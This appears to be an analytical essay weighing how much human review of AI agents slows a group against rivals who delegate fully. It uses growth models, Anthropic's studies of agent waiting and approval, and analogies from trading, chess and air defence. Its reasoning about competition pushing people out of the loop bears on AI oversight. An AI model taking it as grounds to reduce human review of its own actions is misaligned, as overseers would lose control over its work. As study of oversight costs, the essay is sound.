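So far the two groups have started out equal. The strategy-stealing assumption began with a different split, 99% against 1%, and such a large head start should buy the reviewing groups some time. Suppose the delegating group has the 1%, and the reviewing groups, which have the rest, grow at a fraction a of its rate. After the small group has doubled n times, the others have doubled a × n times. The two sides are equal when 0.01 × 2^n = 0.99 × 2^(an), which gives

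n = log₂(99)/(1 − a) ≈ 6.6/(1 − a)

The small group catches up after about 13 of its own doublings if the reviewing groups grow half as fast, and after about 66 if they grow 90% as fast. A single fixed delay would have to last 6.6 doubling times for the small group to catch up.

A small difference in growth rates, kept up for long enough, outweighs a large difference in starting size. A delegating group with 10% of resources would need about 32 doublings in the second case, so starting ten times smaller only doubles the time it takes. That could still be an extremely long time, depending on how quickly resources can double.

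### How fast might resources double?

The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts of AI's effect on growth, which vary widely. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates come to about 0.12% of extra growth a year, and Goldman Sachs expects global output to be 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. In a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over all work within 20 years and annual growth rises from about 2% to 18%. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks annual growth of 30% or more is possible by the end of this decade.

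Higher forecasts are based on how fast factories could multiply instead of on present-day growth. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. He finds that it would double in about a year, or somewhat less than two years once he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. *The industrial explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robot factories using current physical technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says industrial output could double every few years "or even months".

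The next table uses some of these forecasts to estimate how much influence a group loses through a given delay, assuming that the delegating group grows at the forecast rate. The last two columns show how long a delegating group with 1% of resources would need to reach parity.

| Growth of the delegating group | Doubling time | Cost of a single week's delay | Parity if rivals grow 90% as fast | Parity if rivals grow half as fast |
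|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% a year (IMF forecast for 2026) | 23 years | 0.06% | 1,500 years | 300 years |
| 18% a year (Korinek and Suh's scenario) | 4.2 years | 0.3% | 280 years | 56 years |
| 30% a year (Aschenbrenner's forecast) | 2.6 years | 0.5% | 175 years | 35 years |
| Doubling yearly (Binder's forecast) | 1 year | 1.3% | 66 years | 13 years |
| Doubling monthly (for illustration) | 1 month | 15% | 5.5 years | 13 months |

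At present growth rates, a group has little reason to worry that slow review will cost it influence. The handicap takes 300 years to matter, which gives people ample time to notice and respond. In the bottom two rows, they might have a few decades or a few months. The table also understates the contrast between rows. If growth accelerates because AI works faster, a reviewer who reads at the same speed takes up more of each cycle, so a group that starts in the 90% column may end up in the one beside it.

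Forecasters disagree about how seriously to take the lower rows. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them, will keep growth modest for a long time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that their figures put output about 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% annual growth by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they suppose. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, which sends growth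 towards infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

The disagreement arises partly because they address different questions. Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once AI can do all human work, including physical work, and he leaves open when that will be. Even then, he expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because there will be so few robots at the start. Jones and Tonetti are concerned with the period before AI reaches that point. Someone could accept both accounts and conclude that human review will be a small competitive disadvantage for a long time and then a large one.

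A group can also grow much faster than the economy around it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, although from a tiny base that makes the trend unreliable. A manufacturer growing at that rate would lose 2.6% of its relative size from a one-week delay, even while the world economy grew at 3% a year. A maker of robotic arms, whose market doubles about every eight years, would lose less than 0.2% from the same delay.

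### Construction, experiments and scarce parts

The serial formula left out everything that takes time whoever is in charge. Call this time P. It might be the months needed to build a factory or to run an experiment. Each cycle then lasts T + P for the delegating group and T + P + H for the reviewing group, whose relative growth rate becomes

(T + P)/(T + P + H)

However fast the AI gets, the reviewing group's growth rate never falls below P/(P + H) of its rival's, where P is the time the physical work takes and H is the time the review takes. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and that comparable projects outside China typically take two years or more. With a week of review before each project, the reviewing group would keep at least 97% of its rival's growth rate if projects took eight months, and at least 99%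 if they took two years. If the manager can approve the next factory while the current one is still being built, the review causes no delay.

Slow physical steps therefore protect reviewing groups, because they slow rivals too. The economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. While many of them remain, waiting for a manager's signature is one delay among many. Once the others have gone, the reviewing group's growth depends on that signature alone. The first formula that fits a group may stop fitting it within a few years.

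The protection is strongest in industries like construction and weakest in software, where P may be a few minutes of automated testing. It may also weaken over time. Denain and Rivière expect capable robots to help build factories faster after the first few waves of production, which would shorten P and increase the influence lost to the same week of review.

Bottlenecks can also make a delay much worse when they are shortages. Humanoid robots need precision gearboxes at their joints, and Denain and Rivière calculate that current output of the scarcest types would limit world production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Binder expects investors in an automation boom to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A group that waits until Tuesday for approval may then find everything sold, as with the factory that had two interested buyers on Monday evening. None of the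 formulas above account for this possibility.

Forethought makes a similar distinction about the very long run. If growth eventually stops because technology has reached its limits, the countries that are behind will catch up. Even a lead that looked overwhelming will then prove temporary, unless the leader has used it to take something nobody can make more of.

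## How much time do people now spend reviewing AI agents?

To use the delay formulas, a group has to know how much time review adds to each work cycle. That includes the time it takes someone to notice that a proposal is waiting, read it, understand it well enough to judge it, perhaps consult colleagues, and sign off. In the running example, nearly all of the sixteen hours went by before the manager noticed the proposal. If reading and approving it took half an hour, the manager would have saved fifteen minutes by working twice as fast and fifteen hours by checking the queue at six on Monday evening.

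In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published several studies of how long its agents wait for people and how often people step in. Most of the figures come from software work, and none measures review delay directly.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the company's own employees. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, the researchers used personnel records, logs of AI use, counts of work produced, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and hiring managers' notes, and interviewed 17 employees at length.

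Much of the study concerns interactive sessions, in which an employee gives an agent instructions, the agent works, and then it stops until the employee replies. By August 2026, agents in these sessions were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Yet agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

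*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, by converting each department's output into words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43, which is more than a normal working week. Non-technical staff as a whole would need about half a week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read about 6.4 million words each, although a week has only 168 hours.

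These figures estimate how long it would take to read all of the output, not how long anyone spends reading it. The engineers obviously skip nearly all of it, and much of it, such as code that automated tests can check, may not need a reader. But a group that required a person to read every word before anything happened could not run agents the way Anthropic's engineers do.

Employees have responded by spending more of their sessions managing agents. This "meta-work" includes writing plans for teams of agents, having one agent check another's output, and building tools to monitor them. It rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure teams. Dominguez reports that employees had written 8,500 standing instructions for their agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier. Some of this work should reduce later delays, since an agent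 can follow a standing instruction where it would otherwise stop to ask a question.

The evidence on the other parts of review delay is thinner. One part is noticing which requests need attention. One engineer complained that agents present every request as equally urgent. Hochstein connects this to an old finding that automated systems work poorly with people when they don't take into account what those people are busy with. An employee with many agents has to open each request to find out whether it needs attention.

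In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), study co-author Peter McCrory says that Claude can put together a broad overview of research in minutes, but whether the overview is useful depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. Reading speed is therefore a poor guide to review time when the reviewer lacks the expertise to evaluate the work.

People may also be spending more time consulting each other. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. But the company tripled in size that year, which would increase meeting time anywhere, and calendars don't show how many of the meetings were about an agent's proposals.

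### What the 80% includes

It is tempting to take the 80% as the cost of human review, but it probably covers a good deal else.

The waiting time may include nights and weekends. Suppose an agent works from one until five on Monday afternoon and gets its answer at nine on Tuesday morning. It has waited for sixteen of the twenty hours, or 80%, even if the person spent only five minutes on the answer. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that people's use of Claude follows their daily routines, and that some kinds of programming drop off at weekends. Sessions that people leave open when they go home could account for much of the waiting. This matters for judging how hard people are working, but less for competition, because a rival can still buy the factory first during an overnight delay.

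The 80% figure also covers more than approval. 华尔街见闻 describes agents waiting for people to give instructions, confirm results or say what to do next. A group that delegates to AI still has to instruct its agents, so some of this waiting would remain even if nobody reviewed anything.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped working on 500,000 occasions. In 35% of cases, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 21% it needed test results or other diagnostic information, in 13% the request was unclear, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

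If the agents in the workforce study stop for the same reasons, and every kind of wait lasts equally long, waiting for approval would take up about 9% of session time. Counting choices between approaches as review, which seems fair, raises the share to 37%. Both assumptions are shaky, because the data on stops come from the general public's sessions some months earlier, and people may leave a hard choice unanswered for longer than a simple approval. Still, review in the strict sense could easily account for less than half of the 80%.

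Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, but an agent waiting for a reply does almost no computing. The loss from waiting is that results arrive later, and it is small if nobody needed them sooner.

### One session or many

Amdahl's law gives the most a group could gain by eliminating waits in a single session where each step depends on the last. If the agent works for 20% of the time and waits for 80%, removing every wait makes the session 1/0.2, or five, times as fast. Removing only the 37% would make it about 1.6 times as fast, and removing only the 9% about 1.1 times. A fivefold handicap is large in serial work, but it is an upper limit that assumes the agent never has to wait for instructions either.

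However, people usually run more than one session at a time. If the six agent hours per human hour are all working time, and agents in those sessions wait four fifths of the time, there are 30 hours of open sessions for each hour an employee works. Agents would spend 24 of those hours waiting, and nobody could answer that many agents promptly.

A simple example shows why the waiting may then mean very little. Suppose an agent works for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention before it can go on. With four sessions, the person is fully occupied and handles 12 requests an hour, and each agent is idle 25% of the time. If the person opens 11 more sessions, each agent gets its turn only once every 75 minutes, so it works for 15 minutes and waits for 60. The agents now spend 80% of their time waiting, but the group produces as much as before because the person still handles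 12 requests an hour.

So a group can reach 80% by opening more sessions than it needs. But running many sessions also means that a rival's advantage is no longer capped at fivefold. With the same 15 sessions, a rival whose agents need no attention would complete 60 pieces of work an hour, five times as many as the reviewing person. With 150 sessions it would complete 600, while the reviewing person would still be handling 12. The rival is limited by how much computing power it can buy and how much useful independent work it can find.

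In the example, the reviewing group can catch up only by getting more work out of each minute of attention. It would double its output by halving the time it spends on each request, or by having each agent do twice as much before it stops.

### How much agents do between checks

Anthropic's autonomy study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little as many new users arrived. Run length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that people were giving agents less autonomy than the agents could already handle.

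Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved during those months, so the drop in interventions may not have caused any of the gain.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Many of them no longer delay the agent by reviewing each action, but they still have to watch it and decide when to step in.

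A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts. Each prompt led to around ten actions and, on average, 2,400 words of output. At the reading speed assumed in the workforce study, that output would take nearly ten minutes to read, often longer than Claude Code took to produce it.

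Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when they left nearly all the planning to it. This is the closest these studies come to comparing reviewing with delegating, and it suggests that people who keep control need about twice as many prompts for the same number of actions. But users decide how much control to keep partly based on the task, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the difference.

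Expertise made a larger difference. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. A group with knowledgeable people can therefore check in less often and more quickly understand what it is checking. If only a few people know enough to direct an agent through long stretches of work, their time may be scarcer than reviewers' time in general.

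### Are AI companies slower because of it?

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and had helped it release models faster. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next AI. Scientists are still part of this process, so the lab appears to have sped up without removing people from it.

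A release schedule doesn't show how long the AI's work waits for people to review it, so it's hard to tell from the schedule how much review slows the lab down. Shorter waits might not have made much difference, because progress in AI also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about four fifths of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate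 to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If METR is roughly right, a company can speed up considerably while its agents spend most of their sessions waiting. That is reassuring about how fast groups can move while keeping people involved. But we can't infer from it how much faster Anthropic would have gone if its agents had waited less, and a competitor would care about that difference.

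### Outside software

Software work is easy to delegate because people can run a program and see whether it works. It made up nearly half of the almost one million agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers and other developers, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Across the sample, 73% of actions appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude, which classified the actions, tended to report human involvement where there was none. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work can require as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic expects that this could slow the growth of trust. The need for expertise could also make each review longer.

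According to the workforce study, the number of contracts handled per legal employee had risen to 3.1 times its former level since December 2025, deals per salesperson to 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter to 1.4 times. Engineers' code submissions had risen to 5.1 times, although Dominguez trusts that figure least. The gains in sales and recruiting may be smaller partly because customers and candidates also need time to decide, and changes to Anthropic's internal review would not speed up their decisions.

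Laboratory science has a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. A day of review matters less when the physical work is slow, as it is in building a factory.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a wider range of businesses, drawing on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A company that adds agents to its existing chain of approvals may therefore miss much of the benefit. It can reorganise and still keep human review, for example by moving decisions to the people best placed to check them.

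None of these studies compares firms that review their agents' actions with similar firms that don't. The workforce study's most careful comparison followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet adopted them, and adjusted for differences between individuals and between months. Output rose after engineers adopted the agents, and they deleted or reversed agent-written code within 90 days about as often as code they had written by hand. This is good evidence that agents help, but both groups worked at the same company, and the comparison was between engineers with and without agents. To measure how much review reduces output, a company could give all its teams the same agents and randomly choose which teams may let them act without approval.

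Comparing companies would require shared measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. If several labs published these alongside their rates of progress, outsiders could at least check whether the labs with the closest oversight were falling behind.

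## What happened where machines were already faster than human approval?

Some older contests come closer than the studies of AI agents to comparing groups that review with groups that delegate. Stock traders, chess players and air defence crews all had machines that could act sooner than a person could approve, and each group had to decide how much to leave to the machine. Their experiences differ mainly because being late has different consequences for each group. A late order in a trading race earns nothing, a slow chess move uses up clock time, and a late interceptor may let a missile through.

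### Races between trading firms

Suppose a firm offers to sell shares in a British company for 500p on the London Stock Exchange. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and every firm that follows both markets can work out that the shares are now worth 501p. Rivals send orders to buy at 500p, while the seller sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the seller avoids the loss only if its cancellation arrives first. Otherwise, the first rival to reach the exchange buys the shares for a penny less than they are worth, and the others get nothing.

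Traders call this latency arbitrage. It takes no special judgment, because all the firms see the same price change and know how to respond. They differ only in speed, like the two groups in the running example. But a trader who comes second misses the bargain altogether, while the reviewing group might still find another factory on Tuesday.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured how often this happens. Standard stock exchange records leave out failed orders, so they show who won a race but not whether anyone else competed. The researchers obtained every message between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, about 2.2 billion, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants competed for the same share at the same price, some succeeded and some failed, and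 the messages arrived too close together for the second sender to have reacted to the first.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In the median race, the winner beat the first loser by 46 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the most common margin was between five and ten microseconds. About 4% of the time, the message that arrived second won because it happened to pass through the exchange's equipment a little faster. A day's races in one share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds and accounted for 22% of the value traded.

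A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, according to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). That is about 14,000 times the median winning margin, so a trader who took that long to approve an order, or even half as long, would lose practically every race. Making human reviewers faster therefore does not help in these races, although in the growth formulas a group benefits from every hour it cuts from its review delay.

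The average race is worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the trade shows a loss one second later. But the total at stake was around £60 million a year in the UK, and Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide. Six firms won 82% of the races.

The cost of human approval depends on what a trader is trying to do, even among firms that trade the same shares on the same exchange. A firm that needs a person to approve each trade can't win races. If it posts offers for others to accept, it will also lose money whenever the price jumps, because it can't cancel in time. In the researchers' model, such a firm can still break even by allowing for these losses in the prices it quotes, but it earns none of the prizes. For trading outside the races, the cost is about 53p per £10,000 traded, which a pension fund whose managers discuss a purchase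 for a week will hardly notice.

*Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, reports that by 2025 the fastest traders of a share index contract on Eurex, a German exchange, were reacting in about 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds. These traders use chips that can apply only simple rules. Fast software took 4.4 to 4.8 microseconds. For everyone else, including both people and slower algorithms, the middle half of reaction times ran from 107 to 218 milliseconds. This last range is the least reliable because the method treats every order as a reaction to the latest trade, and many slow orders may have been unrelated to it.

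The fast software was better than the fastest chips at predicting the price 15 seconds later. So even in this market, giving up some speed for a better decision can make sense, although the extra computation takes only about four microseconds.

Where an exchange rewards the first order to arrive instead of handling orders in batches, firms will compete over even smaller time advantages. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* (2025) describes a complaint by Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm. Mosaic alleged that some rivals were sending the beginning of an order before they had the news they needed to decide whether to place it. In Mosaic's laboratory tests, this gained up to 6.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and made a firm four times as likely to be first. Eurex said the practice complied with its rules and denied that the new limits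 it planned for April 2026 were a ban.

### The exchange that kept its trading floor

Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most orders for its listed shares by hand until October 2006, more than a decade after shares listed on the rival NASDAQ began trading automatically.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept release on equity market structure* (2010) compares the New York Stock Exchange before and after it automated. In January 2005, the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute small orders and handled 79.1% of trading in its listed shares. By October 2009, the average was 0.7 seconds, but the exchange's share of trading had fallen to 25.1%. Some competitors were by then responding in less than a millisecond.

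It is hard to say how much of the loss was due to slowness. In 2005 the regulator changed a rule that had stopped traders from accepting a worse price elsewhere just because a better one, quoted by people on the floor, took too long to get. Once that protection ended, customers could choose speed. The exchange was also getting faster as it lost share, so the figures don't show how much it would have lost with a steady ten-second delay. They do suggest that a slow institution can keep most of its market while the law makes everyone wait for it, and can lose that market within a few years once the law no longer does.

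The exchange's own trading volume fell much less than its market share because total trading in its listed stocks rose from 2.1 billion to 5.9 billion shares a day. The exchange's part of that total fell only from about 1.7 billion shares a day to about 1.5 billion. Anyone looking only at that figure could have missed how far the exchange had fallen behind.

Over the same period, the number of trades a day rose more than sevenfold and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. A group with few reviewers can sometimes cope with growth by making each proposal bigger, but in this market trades were getting smaller. A firm that wanted a person to approve every trade would have needed several times as many reviewers just to keep its share of the market.

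### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The people who remain in automated trading write the programs, set limits and watch for trouble. At Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, they failed to stop a faulty program that lost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives a detailed account.

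The trouble began with Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It broke large orders into small ones and kept a count so it would stop when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On seven servers that setting would start the new feature, but on the eighth it would start Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

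Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

When trading began, customers' orders reached the eighth server and Power Peg started buying and selling without a limit. Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so incoming orders started Power Peg there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

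Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not show the applicable limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account accumulating the shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the system from sending more orders once the account exceeded it.

Gwern cites Knight as an example of competition pushing people out. He argues that a firm of this kind can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when something goes wrong, those who remain may not find the cause before the losses mount. This fits the 45 minutes, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked the eighth server beforehand. A second technician could have done so without delaying any trades, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. The first email also arrived 89 minutes before the market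 opened, so staff had time to read it.

So people who are too slow to approve individual trades may still have time to approve the program that makes them. During the trading itself, an automatic limit would have helped more than a human reviewer. One of Knight's trading groups already had limits that stopped some strategies when losses grew too large, but the firm's main order system had nothing similar. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

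Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Staff could have spent weeks on that check without slowing the firm's trading.

Trading is a poor guide to most strategic decisions because its results arrive quickly and are measured in money. A firm can find out within seconds whether a trade made money, and over thousands of trades it can learn whether a program is better than the people it replaced. A group that buys a factory or forms an alliance may wait years for the result and never know how the alternative would have turned out. Outside trading, several groups also rarely see the same opportunity in the same fraction of a second.

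### When human help stopped winning chess games

Human reviewers have a better chance in freestyle chess, where players may use any computers and programs they like. Some players let a chess program, or engine, play by itself. Others play as "centaurs", consulting one or more engines and then choosing each move themselves. Both get the same amount of time on the clock, so any time a person spends deciding leaves less for the engine.

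Gwern describes how people's role in computer-assisted chess shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the engine was doing most of the playing, but people who weren't necessarily strong players still added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square, and people's main remaining job was preparing openings.

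Tournament results support the general trend but suggest that it took longer. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, a report on a tournament he directed, Nickel (2014) writes that centaurs did better than engines overall in the events of 2005 to 2008. Their advantage was larger in round-robin tournaments, where they could prepare for a known opponent, than in tournaments that announced pairings at short notice.

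In 2014 the centaurs were still ahead. After 18 of the 29 rounds, they had played 96 games against engines running alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. With a point for a win and half a point for a draw, they led by 53.5 to 42.5. They were slightly lucky to have played White, which moves first, in 54 of those games. If they had played White in half the games and scored at the same rates as White and as Black, they would have scored about 54% instead of 56%.

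This advantage is small and may partly be chance. If the two sides had been equally likely to win each of the 37 games that were not drawn, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten. The centaurs had no advantage over the most successful engine, a private program on powerful hardware. They won four games against it, lost four and drew 22, while scoring 58% against the other engines. A player who could afford that program and its hardware might have done just as well without choosing any moves.

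Nickel writes that people could help by comparing engines that disagreed, deciding which positions deserved longer analysis, and choosing between moves that an engine rated equally. They could also steer the game towards positions that the opposing engine was known to play badly. The centaurs won 20 games and lost four with White, but won only four and lost nine with Black. Nickel infers that people helped mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening, and that they added almost nothing without one.

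This help took time. Each player had 90 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds for every move. An engine plays its prepared opening moves instantly and saves the extra seconds, so 20 such moves gain it five minutes. It can also analyse while its opponent thinks, and may have a reply ready if the opponent plays the expected move. A person has to read the analysis, compare the options and enter the move by hand. Nickel lists slower play and operating mistakes among the centaurs' weaknesses.

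People also trusted the engines when they should have looked further. In one game between two centaurs, Erdogan Günes spent three and a half minutes on a move and chose a line that led to an equal ending. His engines rated the alternative, a queen check, as roughly a draw, but it would have won. His opponent saw the point of the check during those same minutes because a different engine was analysing it. In later tests, one popular engine took 80 minutes to find the first hint that the move was good, while another took three. Günes might have won by comparing more engines, but he followed the ones he had, and the time he spent did not improve his decision.

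By 2017 some leading players thought the human advantage had almost disappeared. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of a tournament that year, a participant called Ozymandias agreed that a centaur plays better than an engine but called the gap between the best of each "negligible". He thought playing as a centaur had become more a matter of style than of strength. Thomas Zipproth, who developed one of the opening books in use, warned that so many games were ending in draws that mouse slips and lost internet connections could decide the results. Another player, Jef Kaan, said he still did better as a centaur, by using his own openings and choosing aggressive moves that one of his engines had suggested. These are players' opinions of their own event, not a controlled comparison, but they fit the narrowing that Nickel's results suggest.

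Freestyle games can't show whether people fell behind because they were slow or because they had nothing left to add. Correspondence chess helps separate these explanations because players have days to consider a move and may use engines freely. If slowness were the only problem, people should still be winning games there.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a margin of 12. Edwards reports that strong correspondence events now regularly end without anyone winning a game.

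As recently as 2017, Edwards could win by doing better research. Against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he played a new move he had prepared before the game. The move seemed to lose a piece, both at first glance and to an engine that did not look far enough ahead. Edwards had the idea and the computer confirmed it. In the world championship final that began in 2020, he tried a plan that was too long for the engines of the time to foresee. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn, then found that the next stage would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Because the rules allow a draw in that case, he had to try something else, and the game was drawn anyway. He thinks such long plans may be the main hope left for human players.

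The chess evidence suggests that human review can fail even when there is enough time for it. Engines improved until people had few mistakes to correct, however long they spent looking. At that point, even a small delay hurts and brings no benefit in return. In 2014, a centaur (a human playing with an engine) still won enough extra games to justify spending a few minutes on review.

But a chess player who adds nothing can usually still get a draw, as long as the engine is good and its moves are entered correctly. Economic growth has no equivalent of a draw, so a group that adds an hour of useless review to each cycle keeps falling further behind. Chess also has fixed rules and clear results, so engines can improve by playing millions of games at almost no cost. A company deciding whether to enter a new country, or how much pollution to accept for a higher profit, has no such record to train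 an AI on. People may keep finding the AI's mistakes in those decisions for much longer than they did in chess, partly because they also decide what counts as a mistake.

### Air defence and the approval of targets

Air defence crews may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, a crew that has to approve each shot separately has less than seven seconds for each, before allowing for the time an interceptor needs to reach its target.

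This is why several defensive systems have automatic modes. The American Patriot system can wait for an operator to approve each launch (a human "in the loop"), or it can fire by itself at targets that meet set criteria while the operator watches and can intervene (a human "on the loop"). Warships also carry weapons with similar automatic modes, including the Phalanx gun, a last defence against incoming missiles.

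On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of how it was flying. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the operators could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the summary, if they had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

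People took part in this decision, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the machine they were supposed to check. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its operators had learnt to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Rules that suit a massed missile attack had proved dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft, where waiting a little longer would often have been better.

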